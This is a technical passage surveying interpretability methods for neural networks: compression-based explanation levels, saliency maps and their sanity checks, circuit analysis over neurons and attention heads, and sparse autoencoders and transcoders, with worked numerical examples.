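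Level 3 allows this because the new diagram as a whole still matches the original, but Level 2 doesn't because nothing in the new diagram computes what the compressing box computed. A preference for short descriptions can therefore remove an intermediate step that the model takes, and the constraint on *R* determines whether the result is acceptable.

### Whether shorter means easier to understand

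Representation complexity is the measure that a computer can minimise, and Gauderis and colleagues observe that research so far has mostly succeeded in reducing this one. Reducing it helps people understand a model only if shorter representations are easier to interpret, or at least not much harder.

They expect this because of a conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligence like a neural network, provided the knowledge inside it is not of too complex a kind. If so, compressing a network that performs well should leave regularities that people can recognise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formulated the conjecture, and Ayonrinde is also an author of the framework. They did not argue for the conjecture and left it to others to define "too complex" precisely.

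They also say it could fail if a network relies on alien concepts, which matter to its computation but which nobody can translate into human terms. The network's shortest description might then consist mostly of such concepts. They also point out that compressing something doesn't generally make it easier to understand, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to read.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression is guaranteed to help if the researcher uses a code that gives shorter descriptions to representations that are at least as easy to interpret. But this condition already includes the link between brevity and interpretability. If a researcher favours sparse diagrams because they believe people find them easier, for instance, the guarantee is only as reliable as that belief. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge this and say that none of their formal results assume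 the conjecture is true.

Another worry is that splitting a model into simple boxes will produce an unmanageable number of wires. In response, they cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a reasonable number of small functions, each with only a few inputs. The theorem shows that such a decomposition exists, but not that a trained network computes its function that way or that a search would find the decomposition.

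Gauderis and colleagues offer theory and no experiments. They cite earlier work in which compression produced interpretable parts, but they calculate description length only for the animal-and-colour classifier, which is small enough to work out by hand.

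## Saliency maps: explanation without a decomposition

A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, by how much it matters to the network's output. A researcher can compute one without breaking the network into parts, so saliency maps are the standard example of Level 0.

### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear case. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but for small changes to one image *I*₀ it behaves almost as if it were, with weights

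*w* = ∂*S*/∂*I*, evaluated at *I*₀,

where *S* is the score of the class in question. A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its entry in *w*. For a colour image, it is the largest absolute value over the three colour channels. Pixels with high saliency are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most.

Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, so they used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. But they had trained their network only to name objects, and it still beat their entry from the year before, which they had trained on object locations.

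A gradient can be zero for an input that matters. The function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 its gradient is 0, even though changing *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fixed this with integrated gradients. The researcher chooses a neutral baseline *x*′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

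IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores of all inputs always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but doesn't determine how to divide it among the inputs. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, with both baselines at 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁. The Shapley method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

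### Two networks that compute |*x*|

Both methods depend only on the function a network computes, so they can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function differently. Here are two ways to compute the absolute value of *x*:

- Network A is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). It has one neuron for positive inputs and one for negative inputs.
- Network B is 2·ReLU(*x*) − *x*. It has one neuron, and a direct connection that subtracts *x*.

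At *x* = 2, with a baseline of 0, the two networks compare as follows.

| | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Output after deleting the ReLU(*x*) neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The gradients are equal at every *x* except 0, where the slope of |*x*| is undefined. But deleting the same neuron has different effects, because in B the direct connection still subtracts 2. Someone who knew only the saliency scores could not predict this difference.

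Sundararajan and colleagues wanted their method to satisfy an axiom they call implementation invariance, which requires identical scores for any two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. They reason that training may reach different weights for the same function depending on its random starting point, and that the scores should not differ as a result. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists other popular methods that satisfy the axiom, including SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

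The axiom makes sense for someone who wants to know how a decision depends on the input, but it rules out any method that would reveal the difference between A and B, which is what someone studying mechanisms wants to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed the logic the network uses.

The invariance holds for gradients with respect to the input, but not for gradients with respect to the weights. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged, but halves the gradient for the incoming weights and doubles it for the outgoing ones. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a test of whether conclusions drawn from weight gradients, such as which weights to prune, still hold after changes like this.

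### Methods that pass through internal units

Some methods that produce saliency maps do use the network's parts. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It divides each unit's score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed.

In network A at *x* = 2, the ReLU(*x*) neuron contributes the whole output, so its relevance is 2. In network B, the neuron contributes 4 and the direct connection contributes −2, so the neuron's relevance is 4. Deleting the neuron lowers each network's output by exactly the neuron's relevance.

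The relevance that reaches the input is 2 in both networks, so the saliency map alone still doesn't distinguish them. The same is true of ReLU networks without constant terms in general, because the basic form of LRP gives the same input scores in these networks as multiplying each input by its gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites this result.

With constant terms, even the input scores can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues use these two equivalent networks as a counterexample:

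*f* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))

*g* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

At *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, *f* and *g* both output 1, and integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both. In *g*, the two inner neurons contribute 2 and −1, and LRP gives the inputs these same scores. In *f*, the two inner neurons contribute 3 and −1, and the constant contributes −1. If LRP divides the output of 1 between the two neurons in proportion to their contributions, the inputs get 1.5 and −0.5.

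Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a fault of LRP. It also means that LRP doesn't fit the description of Level 0, where two models with the same function get the same explanation. LRP assigns its internal scores to the model's own neurons, as at Level 1, but a researcher who keeps only the final map discards most of that information.

### Does the map depend on the trained network?

A saliency map might not even depend on the function the network computes. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and checking whether its maps changed. In one version, they started at the layer nearest the output and worked down until every layer was random, which took 17 steps for the largest network, an image classifier called Inception v3. In another, they randomised a single layer at a time and left the rest trained.

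They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, so a map that explains what a network has learned about the labels should look different for them than for a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps barely changed no matter how much of the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

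The results for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. A bird was still recognisable in the map after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the maps also scored as similar when the researchers ignored the signs of the pixel scores. When they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Shapes survive partly because integrated gradients multiplies by the input. In an image of a white digit on black, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the weights are, and the digit's outline remains visible.

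Plain gradients pass these tests even though they can't distinguish network A from network B. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls the tests necessary but not sufficient.

### Objections to the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions whether saliency methods need to pass sanity checks, and reports that the outcome depends on the task. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so both methods passed.

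Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, tested saliency methods differently, by blurring parts of the image and checking whether the prediction changes as the map implies. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did clearly better on this test than plain and integrated gradients. The paper gives two reasons why the two kinds of test produce conflicting results.

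First, a method that ignored the network and drew random numbers would get close to the best possible score on the randomisation test, because two maps of pure noise have almost nothing in common. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, which may help them pass.

The second is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer, even the output may change little. Binder and colleagues found that the class scores of one such network, ResNet-34, stayed correlated with the original scores after they randomised a layer.

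These objections seem right to me as objections to ranking methods by their test scores.

A saliency map that stays the same after every layer has been randomized is still suspect, because no trained layer remains that could explain it.

Researchers have since changed how they run the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still compares maps at each stage of the randomisation, but omits an image-similarity score that Binder and colleagues had criticised. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses a version that measures how much more disordered a map becomes when the network is randomised. A method that produces pure noise shows no increase, because its maps are just as disordered with the trained network.

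Whether a saliency map passes a randomisation test can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests an image model that produces its own saliency map. After full randomisation, the map's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, which looks like a failure. But the top tenth of image patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor guide for smooth maps with no negative values. For example, the maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity above 0.99, though they rank the two pixels in opposite orders.

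Some results remain hard to interpret. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps that a variant of LRP gave before and after randomising only the last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00. The variant would fail by Adebayo and colleagues' standard, but Binder and colleagues expect a faithful map to stay similar when only the last layers are randomised.

### Tying the map to the internal pathway

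Tests based on outputs have a related weakness. The insertion test restores pixels to a blank image in the order the map ranks them and measures how quickly the network regains its original prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised maps directly for this score. Their maps got the highest insertion scores on the convolutional networks they tested, but the restored pixels often produced the prediction through internal features that the network had not relied on when given the full image.

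To show this, they found the channels that supported the original prediction. (A channel is one filter's responses across the whole image.) They removed channels one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced the predicted class's probability, until that probability was less than half its original value. They then repeated the insertion test without those channels. The optimised maps kept about 79% to 82% of their score, so most of the score did not depend on the removed channels. The same optimisation also produced maps for 92.8% to 97.9% of completely black images, depending on the network.

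The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any step of the optimisation that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. With the strictest version, at most 0.1% of black images produced a map. In one network, VGG16, the similarity between the internal activations and the original ones rose from 0.344 to 0.688. The rise in similarity is weaker evidence, because ClipGrad constrains those activations directly.

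A ClipGrad map depends on hidden activations, so two equivalent networks can get different maps, which violates the implementation invariance axiom. But the map still ranks pixels and doesn't describe what the pathway computes.

Scoring the hidden units gets closer to that. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to the channels inside ResNet-50, an image classifier. At *x* = 2, this would give the ReLU(*x*) neuron a score of 2 in network A and 4 in network B, as LRP does. The researchers computed the channels' contributions for 50,000 images and trained a second network to reconstruct those contributions from a small number of recurring patterns, which captured 85% of the variance on average.

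They then used the patterns to choose which channels to ablate. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced the model's accuracy on black widow spiders but left accuracy on other classes largely unchanged. This is good evidence that the scores track causes inside the network. However, the method is no longer Level 0, because the researcher has to choose internal units first.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) also builds its maps from internal units, but it passes credit between vectors that each hold all the channels at one image position. Each position receives credit according to how far its contribution points along the later vector. For example, if two positions contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4) to a later vector (3, 4), they receive 9/25 and 16/25 of the credit.

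Another option is to make the model use its own explanation. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, build networks that compute a coefficient for each input feature and then output

*y* = *a* + Σ π_d(*x*) · *z*_d,

where *z*_d is a feature people can understand, such as a pixel, π_d(*x*) is its coefficient, and *a* is a constant. The coefficients are the explanation, and the output follows from them by simple addition. For |*x*|, the coefficient would be 1 when *x* is positive and −1 when it is negative. This guarantees that the explanation matches the last step. A neural network still computes the coefficients, and it could find the sign of *x* in many different ways that the explanation wouldn't distinguish.

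### What saliency maps are good for

Saliency maps can show how an output depends on its input. A gradient shows which small changes would affect the score most, and integrated gradients divides the difference between the input's score and that of a chosen baseline among the input features. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for pixels that are enough to preserve the output. Its maps depend strongly on the trained weights. On 100 images, the regions selected with trained and with random weights overlapped by an average of only 4.2% of their combined area.

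Saliency maps can also reveal unintended dependencies. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that the model treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

In a chemistry model, several atoms in a molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours, which should have affected their roles. Finding the cause required examining the network's architecture, which didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed equally.

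## Neurons and attention heads as the units of explanation

At Level 1, a researcher explains a model with the parts its architecture already has, such as neurons and attention heads. The usual method is circuit analysis. The researcher chooses a task, measures how much each component matters to it, and keeps a small set of components and connections, called a circuit, that can still do the task.

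### Finding a circuit

A popular task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers pair this sentence with a counterfactual, such as one in which Mary gives the apple and the right answer is "John". They measure the behaviour as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

The next step is activation patching, an interchange intervention that replaces one component's value with its value on the counterfactual input. The component's effect is the resulting change in the score difference. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two simpler options: setting the component to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a dataset. Zero ablation can put the model in a state that never occurs on real text. Using the average makes this less likely, while activation patching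 uses a value the component actually takes on some input.

The researcher then keeps the components and connections with the largest effects, patches everything else, and checks how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, score this as

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the score difference, *N* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If the difference is 4 in the full model, −4 with everything patched and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 7/8, or 0.875. This is behavioural faithfulness, measured on one task and with one kind of ablation.

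Patching every connection separately takes one model run per connection, which is too slow for large models. Researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead, which takes only a few runs.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit made of attention heads continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mr Quill" and later reaches "Mr" again. Two heads in different layers can work together to predict "Quill":

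1. At the position of "Quill", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and writes "the token before this one was Mr" into the residual stream.
2. At the second "Mr", a head in a later layer attends to positions that carry this mark. It finds "Quill" and raises the score of "Quill" as the next token.

The later head is an induction head. Elhage and colleagues had described such heads in two-layer models, and Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied them in a range of larger ones. They found that induction heads form early in training, at the same time as models abruptly get better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, ablating the heads reduced this ability, but for large models the evidence was mostly correlational.

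This is a multi-step circuit like case B, because the induction head reads an intermediate result that the earlier head wrote. Circuit analysis handles it well, since patching either head removes the prediction and the graph shows both steps and their connection.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a single head could do both steps. The abrupt improvement then appeared even in one-layer models, which had not shown it before. The number of heads in the circuit therefore depends partly on what one head can compute.

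### How well circuits reproduce a behaviour

Mueller and colleagues ran several methods of finding circuits on the Mary-and-John task. They measured faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculated its average distance from 1. In GPT-2 Small, this distance was 0.75 for circuits chosen at random, 0.02 with exact patching of each connection, and 0.03 with the basic gradient estimate. Choosing whole heads and layers instead of single connections gave 0.38, because each head or layer brings all its outgoing connections into the circuit.

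A score of 0.02 is less impressive than it sounds, because a method would also get that score if its circuits failed completely with fewer than 2% of the connections and worked perfectly with more.

Exact patching did worse elsewhere. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B it scored 0.49, against 0.01 for the best gradient method (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, and there exact patching ranked the true connections below the false ones more often than not. They had run it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also suggest a more fundamental reason, that patching one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many are patched together.

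*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results, which come from a competition. One team kept only connections whose effects had the same sign across resampled data. Its circuits scored 0.01 to 0.04 on the Mary-and-John task in four models, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.09 for an earlier method.

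Another team did best on a different measure, which gives higher scores to circuits that do the task better. Its circuits for GPT-2 Small had an average faithfulness of 2.43. A value above 1 means the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the whole model's does. Such a circuit is a worse explanation of the model, even though it performs the task better, because it leaves out components that make the right answer less likely.

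### What Level 1 guarantees and what it misses

Every node in a circuit of neurons and attention heads exists in the model, so a circuit that keeps all the nodes is the original model, with no replacement error. Learned features only approximate the activations they stand for, so a circuit built from them may also need a node for the leftover error, which nobody can interpret. A Level 1 circuit can still be wrong about the model, but only because of what it leaves out or how someone labels the nodes.

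Gauderis and colleagues note that using neurons and attention heads as nodes has a drawback, because a functional unit that spans several components or makes up only part of one has no node of its own.

The circuit for case A has two nodes with no connection between them, and the graph doesn't show that they each compute part of the same result. At *x* = 5, with a counterfactual of *x* = 0, their effects are 3 and 2. A researcher who keeps only nodes with an effect above 2.5 will drop the second and get a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.6. The graph for case B correctly shows two nodes and a connection between them that carries *m*.

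A neuron that responds to two concepts poses the opposite problem. Suppose a neuron is active on French text and also on text that mentions a dog. It appears as a node in both the circuit for French and the circuit for dogs. Each circuit is accurate, but ablating the node to suppress French also disrupts the model's handling of dogs.

When a neuron responds to two concepts, the sign of its activation sometimes distinguishes them. In many current models, each MLP neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream, so its activation can be negative. If French text makes the activation positive and text about dogs makes it negative, a researcher can treat the two signs as separate units and still identify the neuron each belongs to. This doesn't help when both concepts give the activation the same sign.

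### Components with several roles

Trained models contain both kinds of mismatch. Earlier work on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small found four heads that lower the score of the repeated name. These heads carry information about which name is repeated and where it appears in the sentence. Mueller and colleagues tried to assign each kind of information to whole heads. The best assignment gave three heads to position and one to the name, but its predictions had a mean squared error of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. Using learned directions within the heads' outputs instead reduced the errors to 2.20 and 2.08.

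Heads are also often redundant. Kadem and Zheng recount an experiment that removed each of the 144 heads of the language model BERT in turn and found that most contributed little, perhaps because other heads could do the same job.

Individual neurons can be just as hard to label. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B make verbs agree with their subjects. One neuron activates negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and positively, though less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

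### The case for neurons

The same work by Arora and colleagues is also the strongest recent argument for using neurons. Many researchers had moved to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits of these features. They attribute earlier, less favourable results for neurons to two choices.

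Earlier comparisons often used the MLP's output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 coordinates, each a weighted sum over all 14,336 neurons in the layer, so a change in a single neuron shows up in thousands of coordinates. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves, before the final matrix mixes them. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning meaningful quantities with single neurons during training, whereas nothing similar favors aligning them with the coordinates of the output.

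The other choice was how to estimate each unit's effect. Many researchers use a version of integrated gradients, which needs several backward passes through the model. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP. It treats the attention patterns, the normalisation scale and the nonlinear factor in each MLP as constants, fixed at their values on the current input. A unit's score is then

(*v*(*x*) − *v*(*x*′)) · ∂*m*/∂*v*,

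where *v*(*x*) and *v*(*x*′) are its values on the original and counterfactual inputs, and the gradient comes from the simplified model. One backward pass gives the scores of all units.

If a neuron multiplies readings of 3 and 4 to get 12, multiplying each reading by its gradient gives each one a credit of 12, for a total of 24. RelP halves these credits so that they add up to the neuron's value. Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to rank the units, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

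Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the next word should be "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they chose the circuit's units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. They measured faithfulness by setting every unit outside the circuit to its average value. They also ablated only the circuit to check that the behaviour disappeared.

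With integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. With RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as autoencoder circuits. About 200 nodes were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and each neuron counts as a separate node at each token. Neurons also came close to autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

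The connections were harder to reduce. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then took up a case that Anthropic researchers had studied in another model using learned features. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether they could also find the intermediate step, Texas, in neurons.

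In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the summed scores of the model's top five next tokens. This left 257 neurons, each with an automatically written description. They picked out 23 by hand that had especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the six groups the Anthropic researchers had found: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

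They tested the groups by multiplying each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and each change fitted the group's label. When they suppressed "Texas", for example, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

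This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step and that a few neurons carry much of it, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit is interpretable. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons, 9% of those they found, because they had clear descriptions, and sorted them into groups that were already known. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

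Addition gave a similar result with less selection by hand. A search over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer, found at least one good indicator for each of the ten digits. As a check, the same search for remainders after division by 2 to 9 found almost nothing except one neuron for 2 and one for 5, which both divide 10.

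### A small circuit can have units with mixed meanings

A circuit's size is the number of units that matter for one task, so it doesn't measure how many other tasks those units serve. A neuron that responds to both French and dogs adds one node to the French circuit, just as a neuron that responds only to French would.

One of the addition neurons contributes when the answer ends in 7, but its automatic description is about years in discussions of US presidents. Another contributes when the tens digit is 6, and its description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s. The descriptions might be poor, or the neurons might respond to a digit wherever it occurs. Either way, someone who had only the circuit and the descriptions would not learn what the neurons do in addition.

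Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested directly whether neurons have mixed meanings. They compared neurons, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, with the features of transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. An automated test measured how distinctive each unit's activating texts were. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the texts that activated them most strongly, but noticeably worse on texts drawn from the whole range of activation.

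A neuron can have a clear meaning when it is strongly active and several meanings otherwise. This may be enough for circuit analysis, which picks out units with large effects on a particular input, but not for predicting what will change across all text when the neuron is ablated.

### Benchmarks of neurons against learned features

Mueller and colleagues compared the two kinds of unit on a different task, finding which units hold a particular piece of information. They trained a mask to select units, swapped those units' values between two prompts, and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers. The last column is for directions trained specifically to pass this test.

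| Information | Original coordinates | Autoencoder features | Trained directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a science question | 63 | 54 | 76 |
| The right answer itself | 82 | 70 | 88 |
| A city's continent | 66 | 64 | 75 |
| A city's country | 53 | 49 | 57 |
| A city's language | 54 | 53 | 62 |

Autoencoder features never beat the original coordinates. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates "neurons", but they are coordinates of the residual stream, so the result is evidence against these autoencoders rather than for MLP neurons. The last column also suggests that the original coordinates are not the best units. In the 2025 competition, the one team that worked on this problem improved on earlier scores with learned projections, some of them nonlinear.

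Two other comparisons examine MLP neurons. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) showed that neurons can match learned features on standard benchmarks if only strongly active neurons are counted. Their own study, the most recent (October 2026), had mixed results.

Researchers first kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer, typically about 50, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately than a constant guess and badly disrupted the model's predictions. They then trained a linear map to correct each layer's output. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the originals than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, although transcoders still reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately.

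The correction weakens the Level 1 guarantee. Each unit is still a neuron of the model, but its effect on the residual stream now passes through a matrix that the original model doesn't have, so replacement error returns.

Many transcoder features were near-copies of neurons. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, features that closely matched a single neuron in both what they read and what they wrote made up 57.9% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 82.8% in the largest. They were much rarer in early layers. The other features were less reproducible. Of about a million features in one transcoder, only 22,000 reappeared when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained it from a different random start, and nearly half of those were near-copies of neurons.

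Transcoder features do better than neurons on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons scored an average of 0.988 out of 1 at telling texts with the phrase from texts without it, but they weren't dedicated to the phrases. The text that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons and uses only some of them on each token, the figure for neurons rose to 20.1%.

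A concept can also be clearer in a combination of neurons than in any one of them. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond, but all three also respond to unrelated things, so a Level 1 circuit would show them as separate nodes with mixed meanings. Some transcoder features at that layer combine two to four neurons and respond to red alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate meanings that neurons mix, though they are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

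## Replacing one layer at a time with sparse features

A researcher can look for meaningful combinations of neurons by training a second network. The two main kinds are sparse autoencoders and transcoders. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls both "interpretable replacement networks" and says researchers use their features as a proxy for the model. Transcoders are the usual example of Level 2 because each is trained to match a particular layer.

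### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes in a vector *x*, such as the residual stream at one layer, and outputs an approximation *x̂* of the same vector. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic version as

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_pre) + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_pre.

The entries of *z* are the feature activations. Each feature has an encoder, a row of *W*_enc that determines how active the feature is, and a decoder, a column of *W*_dec that is the direction the feature adds to the output. The set of features is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more features than *x* has dimensions.

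Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each feature's activation and so keeps most features at zero on any given input. Without it, the autoencoder could copy *x* by using many features at once, and no single feature would have to mean anything.

The penalty also shrinks the autoencoder's output. Suppose one feature, with activation *z*, could reconstruct a value of 5 exactly. The loss is (5 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 5 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the autoencoder outputs 4.5. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* most active features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and penalises the number of active features instead of their size.

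### From describing activations to replacing a computation

A transcoder has nearly the same form, but its input is what an MLP layer reads and its target is what the layer writes. Its loss is

‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ,

where TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output.

This small change in the loss makes a large difference to what the features are meant to explain. Olah (2025) writes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that he underappreciated this at the time. An autoencoder describes a representation, so if its features have clear meanings and add up to the activations, they are a valid account of what the activations contain, however the model computed them. A transcoder is meant to describe the computation itself. It can have clear features and a small error on ordinary text but still get from input to output in a different way from the layer, in which case its outputs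 may differ from the layer's on unusual inputs.

Researchers accepted this risk because autoencoders make it hard to follow a circuit through an MLP layer. An autoencoder feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of a feature before the layer on a feature after it varies with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one text. This result doesn't show whether Polish surnames always activate the later feature, or whether English surnames would too.

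With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature *i* to a later feature *j* at the same token is

*z*ᵢ · (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ),

where *d*ᵢ is the earlier feature's decoder and *e*ⱼ is the later feature's encoder. If *z*ᵢ is 3 and the product of the two vectors is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later one's input. Only *z*ᵢ depends on the text. The other factor comes from the weights, so a researcher can list everything that would activate a feature without running the model at all.

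### The first tests

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on three language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced an MLP layer with its transcoder and measured how much the model's loss rose on 3.2 million tokens of web text. For a given number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders trained on the layer's output. But the researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so the autoencoders might have done better with a rate tuned for them.

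They also examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, a difference too small to favour either kind.

In a more demanding test, the researchers chose a random feature in GPT-2 Small and tried to work out its meaning from its connections alone, without reading any text that activated it. They traced its inputs back to features for semicolons, years, surnames and opening brackets, and guessed that it responded to semicolons inside citations that list several works. The texts that activated it most strongly confirmed the guess.

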